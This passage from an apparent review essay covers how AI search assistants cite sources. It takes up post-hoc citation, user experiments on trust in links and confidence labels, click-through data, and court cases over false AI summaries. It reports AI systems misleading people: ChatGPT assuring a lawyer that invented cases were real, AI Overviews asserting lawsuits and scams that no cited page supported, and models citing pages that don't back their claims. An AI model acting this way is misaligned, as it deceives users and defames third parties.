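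Khan and Bhuyan disagree. They think post-rationalization misleads even a careful reader, who opens the cited page, finds the claim's wording there and is reassured. Their own example doesn't support this. A reader who followed the link to the Batman cartoon would find an unfinished sentence at the end of a plot summary, and would have good reason to be suspicious.

A model that answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each page on the subject independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in a way that matches the model's own mistake. If the user picks one page in advance and it agrees, the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. But if the model searches five pages for one that agrees, it will find one 41 percent of the time even when the claim is false. Finding one therefore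 raises the probability that the claim is true to only 71 percent. The user who opens the link doesn't see the other four pages, which may disagree. If pages are wrong in this way only 1 percent of the time, the two probabilities are 99 and 95 percent, so the problem matters little when the sources are very reliable.

A user who doesn't open the link has more at stake. They believe the claim because the FDA supposedly said it. If the model answered from memory, they are in the same position as Phil in the orca example.

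But a user who only wants a true answer might reply that the model's memory is often correct. A model that always followed its pages would date the iPhone to 1967 whenever a page did, so on settled facts, some reliance on memory protects the user from bad pages.

Walters and colleagues' main experiment shows that the reply fails when facts have changed. They collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as athletes' clubs and warnings on drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered 93.5 percent of plain questions correctly, so it was mostly using what it found. In a controlled test of Luna and six open-model setups, the researchers also checked the citations. The cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers and 6 of 694 current ones. So users will usually notice an outdated answer if they open the link, but they get no warning if they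 don't.

Opening the cited link doesn't always help a reader catch a mistake. In August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The mistake may have come from the search results rather than Luna's memory, in which case the answer correctly reported what an outdated page said.

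Wallat and colleagues suggest that an assistant should name "model memory" as its source when a claim came from there. Users who never click the citations would then at least know that the claim didn't come from an agency. But it is hard to know when to apply the label. The best signal Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's predictions with and without the pages, but even when it was most precise, most of the claims it flagged had come from the pages. The signal detects whether a model could have produced a claim from memory, which doesn't establish that it did.

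Users may also treat two links as two confirmations. Two pages are independent if their authors got their information separately, so a user who opens both and finds separate research has two confirmations, however the model chose the pages. A user who only counts the links may have no confirmation at all. Command R+ cited an average of three passages for each phrase, and the answer about *Smokey and the Bandit* had three citations for a year that appeared in none of its passages.

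It is safer to count the assistant and the page it cites as one source. If the model took the claim from the page, its agreement with the page adds no evidence. If it answered from memory, the agreement might be independent confirmation, and a citation that isn't causally faithful would then support the claim more strongly than one that is. But the model may have learned the claim in training from an older version of the same page, and the user can't tell which of these happened.

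## Experiments on users: do citations make people trust the right answers?

A link can help or mislead readers, depending on how they interpret it. Researchers study this by changing what appears beside an answer, such as links or a confidence label, and measuring how much people believe the answer. Most of these experiments measure average trust, which can rise even if people get no better at telling true answers from false ones. Only an experiment that includes both right and wrong answers can show whether people's trust has come to match the answers' accuracy more closely.

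### The same words, with and without links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured trust among 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and the other four were about inflation, jobs that AI might replace, adult vaccines and climate change. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. Participants also said how willing they would be to share the answer with an interested friend.

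The wording of each answer was the same in every group. One group saw it presented as an AI answer without links, and another saw it as an ordinary Google result not written by AI. Four more groups saw the AI version with one addition each. The table shows how many points each change moved the average on the seven-point scale.

| Change in what people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
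| Ordinary search label instead of AI label | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links added | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One good link replaced with a bad one | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlighting of well-supported and doubtful claims | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Low instead of high user approval | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| General explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small. Adding links raised trust by an average of about 0.09 points. The approval figures, which the researchers made up, had more than twice that effect.

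Li and Aral report in their abstract that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent observations, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. As a stricter test, they reshuffled the group assignments 500 times. In 27 percent of the shuffles, the gap in trust was as large as the real one, so the real gap could easily be due to chance. The lower willingness to share AI answers held up under this test (p = 0.02), as did the effect of links on trust (p = 0.03). A third of the participants had never used a generative search engine, and frequent users trusted the AI answers more, so the AI label may matter even less now.

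Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who worked outside technology. They significantly increased trust on only three questions, and the answer to one of those was partly wrong. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI had recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It had cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who read the title could have spotted the mistake.

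The researchers tested bad links on the seven other answers whose original links were sound. For each participant, they put one broken or irrelevant link into three of these answers, chosen at random. Trust was almost the same with or without the bad link, and the data make a fall of much more than 0.05 points unlikely. However, the other links in each answer still worked, and in five of the seven answers the bad link was broken, which participants could discover only by clicking it. Only two answers had an irrelevant link, and the estimate for those is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the whole benefit of links. The experiment supports the claim that people overlook one bad link among several, but it doesn't show how they would react if every reference were fabricated.

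Li and Aral assigned participants to groups at random, so they can conclude that the links caused the higher ratings. The ratings are weaker evidence of how people would behave, because the participants hadn't asked the questions, had nothing at stake in the answers and made no decision based on them. Someone could call an answer about vaccines trustworthy and still ask a doctor. The researchers also recorded clicks, but these are a poor measure of how often people checked sources, because the AI group made about half a click more per page than the ordinary search group even though neither had reference links to open.

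### Do the links have to be relevant?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citation, one citation or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others got addresses that belonged to other people's questions.

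On a scale of 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance, so almost all of the gain came from the first citation.

After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The abstract says that even random citations increased trust, but Ding and colleagues don't report a statistical test of the 0.13-point increase. They found no significant difference in trust between answers whose random citations people had checked and answers without citations.

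The lower ratings for random citations than for relevant ones are puzzling, because the two looked exactly the same until someone hovered over them, and people did that for fewer than 10 percent of the answers with citations. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, their ratings would have had to drop by nearly three points. But the answers with random citations that people checked scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People also didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions after checking a random citation. Different people saw the two kinds of citation, and the analysis again treated all ratings from one person as independent, so the gap may be largely chance. If so, the result doesn't conflict with Li and Aral's finding about bad links.

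People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but it seems at least as likely that they checked because they already doubted the answer.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people with questions they wanted answered. On the researchers' website, two anonymous assistants answered each question, and the user could vote for the better answer. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations, but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association with votes (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

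This fits the idea that people count links without reading them, but Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Longer answers also won more votes, and they have room for more citations of every kind. A vote shows which answer a user preferred, not whether the user believed it, since someone may choose the fuller of two answers while doubting parts of both.

The votes didn't closely match how suitable the sources were either. Answers that cited social media or community blogs got slightly more votes, and answers that cited Wikipedia got slightly fewer. The researchers looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for news.

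### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether links help people reject false answers. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They submitted each answer after seeing one from an invented assistant called Theta. Participants were not told that Theta was right half the time.

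Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some came with three working links. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | +5 |
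| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 |

When participants saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so a false answer often matched what the participant already thought. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links made trust better calibrated by increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

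Averaged over right and wrong answers, links without an explanation slightly lowered agreement, from 73 to 71 percent, so the average hides the improvement.

The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary use because real assistants usually give both an explanation and links. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers only from 83 to 77 percent, even though the linked pages were accurate.

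When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links made participants less likely to accept it but raised their rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. They also became more confident in their own final answers, most of which were wrong. This difference between ratings and choices is a good reason not to treat Li and Aral's trust ratings as a measure of how many people would act on a bad answer.

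Most of the benefit seems to have come from opening the links. People opened one in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, though participants in an online experiment may click more or less than people do in ordinary use. When Theta was wrong, 37 percent of those who opened a link gave the right answer, compared with 24 percent of those who had links but didn't open them and 20 percent of those who had none. Part of the difference may reflect who chose to click. Most of those who opened a link still got the question wrong, perhaps because they skimmed or because the fact they needed was hard to find on a long page.

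Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them in Brazil. People still accepted these three answers 70 percent of the time, even though the explanations contained the facts that refuted them. They accepted the other nine 83 percent of the time. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so differences between the questions could account for some of that gap.

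A convincing explanation may also discourage people from looking at the evidence. Kim and colleagues saw a slight tendency of this kind. When Theta was right, participants opened links in 25 percent of cases if it gave an explanation and 28 percent if it didn't. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found the same tendency in AI-assisted fact-checking. Participants consistently used the evidence to check the AI's verdicts, but they used it less when they also had an explanation, unless the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

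Citations may help more when the evidence takes almost no effort to inspect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations for claims about website traffic. Hovering over a figure such as "31.3%" showed the calculation behind it. In one experiment with 90 people, participants judged correct claims to be more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another with 90 people, participants judged incorrect claims to be less accurate. These results are encouraging, but a short calculation is much easier to check than a web page, where the reader has to find the relevant passage and interpret it.

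### Confidence labels and source icons

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared links with statements of how confident the AI is. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all Americans who already used AI chatbots. Four of the six researchers list Meta as an affiliation, and one of those also lists OpenAI. Both companies run chatbots and have a commercial interest in knowing which labels make users trust them. The experiment also asked participants how likely they were to use the chatbot or recommend it. But the researchers argue that labels should help people form accurate expectations rather than maximize trust, and their results give a company little reason to think any label will win users over.

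The interviewees, who were all under 30, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what that would mean. If "85% confident" appeared under an answer about a medicine, some would take it as the probability that the answer is correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that is accurate. Others would think that 85 percent of the answer came from the cited source, which is closer to a measure of support than of truth. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. The meaning matters because users who expect 15 wrong answers in every 100 have more reason to check than users who think the AI has already done so.

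In the survey of 1,000 people, 95 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. About four in five said they had received inaccurate information from one in the past 30 days. Nearly everyone said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. They were more likely to look something up elsewhere or review the AI's sources than to ask the AI how confident it was. Around 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59 percent for everyday matters such as recipes.

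Each participant in the experiment then saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong:

- A snake plant needs little water and indirect light. The wrong answer recommended daily watering and direct sun.
- A force of 4 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram block at 2 meters per second squared. The wrong answer multiplied the numbers and got 8.
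- The blood-pressure drug labetalol usually starts at 100 mg twice a day. The wrong answer said 500 mg.

Some screenshots showed the answer with nothing added. Others included a high or low confidence rating, shown as a small label, a larger bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest included source icons, either alone or with a sentence that sounded confident or doubtful.

Before people learned whether an answer was right, they could barely tell. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. A high confidence rating raised an answer's score about as much as being right did. Answers with high confidence scored 3.77 and answers with low confidence 3.62, although the researchers had assigned the confidence ratings without regard to correctness. People were therefore willing to follow the confidence rating, which would help them if it were accurate and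 mislead them if it weren't. Warren and colleagues found no sign that any design with a confidence cue helped people separate right answers from wrong ones.

The type of indicator made even less difference. Small confidence labels and source icons produced the highest initial trust, but the difference was significant only in comparison with percentages, not with showing no indicator. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, so people may not place the most trust in the indicator they say they prefer. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault in an indicator, since half the answers were wrong. People also trusted medical answers less than the others, whatever appeared beside them.

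The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones, and the differences between indicators disappeared. That isn't surprising, since people who already know whether an answer is right have little use for a hint about its accuracy. Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high confidence rating, and Warren and colleagues conclude that people punish a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users a minute later whether the answer was right, so the ratings from before the reveal are more relevant to everyday use.

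### Where the results conflict

Li and Aral found that links raise average trust, as did Ding and colleagues, while Warren and colleagues found no significant gain from source icons over a plain answer. The difference may be due to sample size. Most of Warren and colleagues' participants saw some form of confidence cue, leaving only about 500 who saw source icons alone and about 500 who saw no indicator. With groups that small, an effect the size of Li and Aral's would usually go undetected. The icons were also part of a picture, so participants couldn't click them and could be reassured only by seeing them.

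The more important conflict is over whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Links helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but nothing in the screenshots that Warren and colleagues showed people helped much. The most likely reason is that Kim and colleagues' participants could open the links, and some did, while people looking at screenshots couldn't see what the sources said. If so, a link improves people's judgment when they read the page, and otherwise mostly makes the answer look better.

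Even the favorable result depends on the quality of the linked pages. Kim and colleagues' pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so when Theta was wrong, readers could usually find out from the page. In CITETRACE, by contrast, about three in ten citations led to a page that didn't make the claim, and a reader who opens one of those may learn only that the claim is unconfirmed. The hardest case is a wrong answer that correctly reports a mistaken page, because the page would support the error. None of these experiments set out to test how much more firmly people would believe the answer after opening the link.

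## Observation and surveys: how often users check, and whom they blame

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who knew researchers were studying them, opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had one. Records of ordinary browsing show much less clicking, while survey respondents report more.

### What browsing records show

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on data from 900 US adults who let an app record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. In April, the researchers reran the participants' Google searches, and about 12,600 of nearly 69,000 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

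The 1 percent figure is approximate. Pew matched the next address each person visited against the first three links in the summary, so it missed clicks on later links. But it also credited the summary with clicks on pages that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which raises the figure. Some summaries may also have changed between March and April.

It is less clear that summaries caused the drop from 15 to 8 percent, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 8 percent of searches with one or two words and 53 percent of those with ten or more. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may need only a sentence.

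People sometimes click a link to read more rather than to check a summary, and someone who doubts a summary may open an ordinary result or search again. But even if every click on either kind of link had been a check, people would have checked on only about 9 percent of visits.

These records are also getting old. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) describes a newer Pew survey in which 59 percent of US adults said they saw the summaries often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025.

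### Students who had to judge accuracy

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions included why leaves change color in the fall, and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers asked the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but didn't mention the references. They recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked a reference.

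The rates of hovering and clicking were both below 25 percent for every assistant. ChatGPT's were the highest, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Hovering can show readers where a link leads, which helps them judge whether the source is suitable, but they usually have to open the page to find out whether it supports the answer.

The students clicked surprisingly little, given that their task was to judge accuracy. But they had nothing at stake, and may have already known why leaves change color. Twelve students are also too few for a precise estimate, and the paper's main text doesn't explain whether the 12 percent is a share of answers or of references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked 12 percent of them, they opened about one page per answer, which would be a fair amount of checking.

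Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania take this as a sign that people accepted answers without verifying them. They may be right, but a person can be satisfied with a clear answer and still be unsure whether it is true.

### Reassurance from links nobody opened

Interviews give a better idea of what people think of a link they don't open. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to find the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a weekend trip with a museum and a restaurant. The participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterward.

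Most participants said they would need to check any answer with real consequences. But on matters of fact, they trusted citations regardless of which website they linked to, and the links eased their worries about invented information. One participant liked being able to trace a claim to actual data. Another said they wouldn't open the cited page if the answer already gave the information they needed, adding, "I don't want to spend more time on it."

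A third participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot listed some, including bleeding and bruising, and cited a site the participant trusted because it seemed to belong to a British health service trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, the participant looked again and found that it offered training in how to talk to people in distress, with "sage and thyme" as a mnemonic. The participant still found the drawbacks plausible but began to wonder whether they were true. Without the interviewer's question, the participant probably would not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant.

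All 20 participants were students at one London university, where references are usually accurate and lecturers expect them. Seymour and colleagues suggest that this background made them more trusting, so people who rarely read academic work may respond differently. The interviews show how someone can sincerely believe in checking and still not do it, because the link makes a particular answer seem safe, but they can't show how common this kind of reassurance is.

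Many participants who described how they would check said they would use a search engine. Several thought Copilot itself worked by summarizing search results, which is roughly correct. A new search could reveal that Copilot had misreported a page, but it would be less likely to reveal errors in the pages themselves if it returned the same ones.

### What people say about trust and links

The newest large survey of attitudes is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, which covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), who worked on the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75 percent of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72 percent of those who used it for news. People who distrust AI are less likely to use it, so these figures would probably be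 lower for the whole population. The figures also measure general trust, and someone who generally trusts AI answers may still doubt a surprising one.

People seem to use AI more for speed and ease than for reliability. When asked why they use it, 64 percent of respondents chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

In an earlier survey, for its report on chatbots and news, the Reuters Institute asked how often people click through to the original story. Across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines. These percentages understate how often users click, because they include people who don't use these services for news. Only 9 percent of the sample used chatbots for news, and about 44 percent of those users said they always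 or often click through (between 37 and 53 percent, allowing for rounding).

People gave similar answers about AI summaries in search results. A third said they consistently click through to the sources, while 28 percent said they rarely or never do, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports on a British survey of 1,000 people that Ipsos conducted for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Of the ChatGPT users, 26 percent said they would click at least one link to a media site in an answer. The share was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary.

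| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, browsing records | Visits to pages with a summary that led to a click on one of its links | 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, observation | Clicks on ChatGPT's references by students judging accuracy | about 12% |
| Reeves, survey | ChatGPT users who say they would click a media link | 26% |
| Social Science Research Council, summary of a survey | People who say they consistently click through from AI search answers | about 33% |
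| Reuters Institute, survey | Chatbot news users who say they always or often click through | about 44% |

### Why surveys show more checking than records

Part of the difference arises because one figure counts people and the other counts visits. Pew's totals imply that people who saw any summaries saw about 24 each during the month. Suppose 100 people see 24 summaries each and together click a source in 1 percent of them, which makes 24 clicks. If each click came from a different person, about a quarter of the group clicked a source that month and can truthfully say they sometimes do.

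But this can't explain the whole gap. If a third of those 100 people clicked on even one summary in five, they would make about 158 clicks, more than six times as many as Pew's rate implies. Some people must be overstating how often they click, unless survey respondents behave very differently from the people in Pew's panel. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds better. They may also remember an important search, such as one about a drug, more easily than the many routine ones about things like films.

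But browsing records also miss some checking. A user might call a pharmacist, open a book or search on another device, and looking elsewhere was one of the more common checks in Warren and colleagues' survey. Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 percent told the Reuters Institute that they ask a chatbot how reliable a news source is. They might well describe that as checking, though they are still relying on a chatbot.

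Many people don't read the summaries, so in some of the visits Pew recorded, the user had nothing to check. Someone who scrolls past a summary and leaves hasn't accepted its claims.

The records are much better evidence of how often people open a cited page than the surveys are. They are weaker evidence of how often people check in other ways, and neither measures how often people check the answers that matter most to them.

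### When not clicking is reasonable

A low rate of clicking can be sensible, since checking isn't always worth the effort. Many searches are about trivial things, and often the user half knows the answer. If only one summary in a hundred concerned something that mattered, a click rate of 1 percent could be about right, but the same rate would be alarming if all the searches were about drug doses. Pew's figures don't separate trivial searches from important ones, so we can't tell from them whether people check too little.

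Knowing whether users check the answers that most need checking would be more informative than knowing how often they click. A little evidence suggests that doubt prompts some clicks. According to the Reuters Institute, people who click through to news stories from chatbots are more likely than those who do so from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about the source. Copilot users also distinguished between gathering ideas and acting on an answer. But people who check only what looks doubtful will miss errors that look plausible.

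Leaving a link unopened is also different from being reassured by it. A user can read that a film came out in 1994 and move on without losing anything by not clicking. But if the link makes them surer of the date, they are treating it as evidence without knowing what the page says. That can be reasonable for a user who has found the assistant's links accurate on similar questions, but few people click often enough to find out. At 24 summaries a month and a click rate of 1 percent, a user would take about seven years to open 20 cited pages. Even if all 20 supported the assistant's claims, its error rate could still be fairly high.

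### Whom people hold responsible

A source's reputation does seem to affect trust in an answer that cites it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), which draws on the same AOP survey, reports that more than 90 percent of respondents trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source. The figure was about 25 percent when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10 percent when they completely distrusted it.

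The AOP's members benefit if AI companies believe they need publishers' names, and a correlation like this could arise partly because some people are more trusting in general. The result also seems to conflict with the Copilot interviews, in which people trusted links to any website. Perhaps people care about the source when a survey draws attention to it but often don't notice it when they want a quick answer. In either case, citing a source can make people trust a sentence that the source's page doesn't support.

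There is less evidence about whether blame passes back to the source in the same way. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK about AI in media, found that 63 percent look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. This result is easiest to understand when a broadcaster uses AI in its own work, because it chose the tool and vouched for what it published, whereas it did not choose ChatGPT or vouch for the output when ChatGPT garbles one of its stories. A survey could test whom people blame in that second case by describing a specific error and asking separately about the AI company, the broadcaster and the user.

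The low click rates give news organizations some reason to worry. When an answer cites the BBC for a claim that users later learn is false, only those who opened the article would know whether the BBC or the assistant made the mistake. The rest will remember, at best, that the answer named the BBC. They could lose trust in the BBC over something it never said, and keep trusting the assistant that made the error.

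Users may also blame themselves. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, participants in Seymour and colleagues' study often thought they should have written a better prompt. They were partly right, since wording affects what an assistant finds. But the participants could see most of these failures. If they also blamed their prompt for a false claim, they would try to improve their next question and have no reason to trust the next answer less.

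## Case reports: false attributions, planted pages and who was held responsible

When an assistant misreports a source, users may blame the assistant, the source or the way they asked. Since 2023, a growing number of courts have ruled on who is responsible. Their decisions and reporters' tests of planted pages show what harm a failure can cause and who bears it. They can't show how often assistants fail, because accurate summaries don't lead to lawsuits.

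### Court filings that cited invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline in New York, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions showing the claim wasn't too late. The resulting brief cited several decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had replied that the case was real and that he could find it in the standard legal databases.

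Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. When the court asked for copies, Schwartz's side filed text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

Castel did not object to lawyers using AI, but a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca had signed the brief, so he had vouched for the cases even though he hadn't used ChatGPT himself. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

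The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It now has more than a thousand entries, so the problem extends beyond one careless firm. The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI research was accurate or the inventions that no one noticed. Audits of links are better evidence of how common fabricated references are.

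### A chatbot that contradicted its own link

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling after a relative's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to the airline's page on the subject, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

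In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, after its chatbot misstated a policy. An Air Canada employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the chatbot's link. The tribunal replied that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another.

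Responsibility is easy to assign in this case because Air Canada both set the policy and ran the chatbot that misstated it. If ChatGPT had misstated the policy instead, the airline would have said nothing false. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal had no information about the technology behind the chatbot.

### Accusations that no cited page made

The complaint by Wolf River Electric (2025), a solar installer in Minnesota, describes a Google search for "wolf river electric lawsuit" in September 2024. Google's AI Overview answered that the company was facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. It cited four sources:

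- a *Star Tribune* article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels
- a customer review on Angie's List
- a 2022 announcement by the attorney general of a lawsuit against other solar businesses and lenders
- a local news report on the same lawsuit

According to the complaint, none of the four reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, and the last two never mentioned the company. The lawsuit was real, but it was against other companies. The overview seems to have merged pages about the same industry into one false statement. Later searches produced different versions. In one, the attorney general had sued "solar lending companies, including Wolf River Electric", although the company says it doesn't lend money.

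These are Wolf River's allegations, and no court has tested them in the rulings reported so far. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the company's account of a customer who canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had shown, even after the chief executive explained that it was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, but did not decide whether Google is liable.

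The homeowners who canceled could have opened the links, but they had little reason to. Someone choosing among installers loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting an honest one, so by the rule for when to check, a few minutes of reading may not be worth it. The company bears almost all of the loss. Users can therefore check as much as makes sense for them and still seriously harm the person or business an answer describes.

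A German publisher had a similar experience. LG München I (2026), the official text of a judgment by a regional court in Munich, reproduces two overviews that appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the publisher's shop, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Both overviews began with "Yes". One said that the firm was known for dubious practices such as subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. It also linked the publisher to companies with which the publisher said it had no connection. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and that warning didn't mention the publisher.

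The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Google later pointed out in court that customers had posted real complaints about the publisher on review sites. The court still prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

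In a third case, an assistant confused two people. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who had recently left a post as professor at a university hospital. On August 28, 2026, a colleague told the doctor what Google's AI Mode returned for a search on the doctor's name and the German word for suspension from work. The answer described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September had no effect either. On September 24, a regional court in Aachen banned the statements.

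The Aachen court thought Google could easily have discovered the mistake by showing its own AI the doctor's objections. That would be a weak test if the AI also withdraws true statements when someone objects to them. Comparing the answer with the cited pages, as the Munich court had in mind, would be a better test.

### Whose statement is a summary?

Google's main defense in Munich was that it had only displayed what other websites said. German law gives ordinary search engines considerable protection on this ground, because they can't investigate every page they list. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

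Munich Regional Court I (2026, English translation) ruled that the overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had weighed the results, organized them under its own headings and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court accepted that users might be able to check the links, but held that people remain liable for a statement even when further research could refute it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, since many people read only the headline. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

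The court also noted that the publisher couldn't sue the websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as it argued, nobody would be answerable for a false summary whose error took some work to find. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling may not last. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that Google had told reporters it would appeal.

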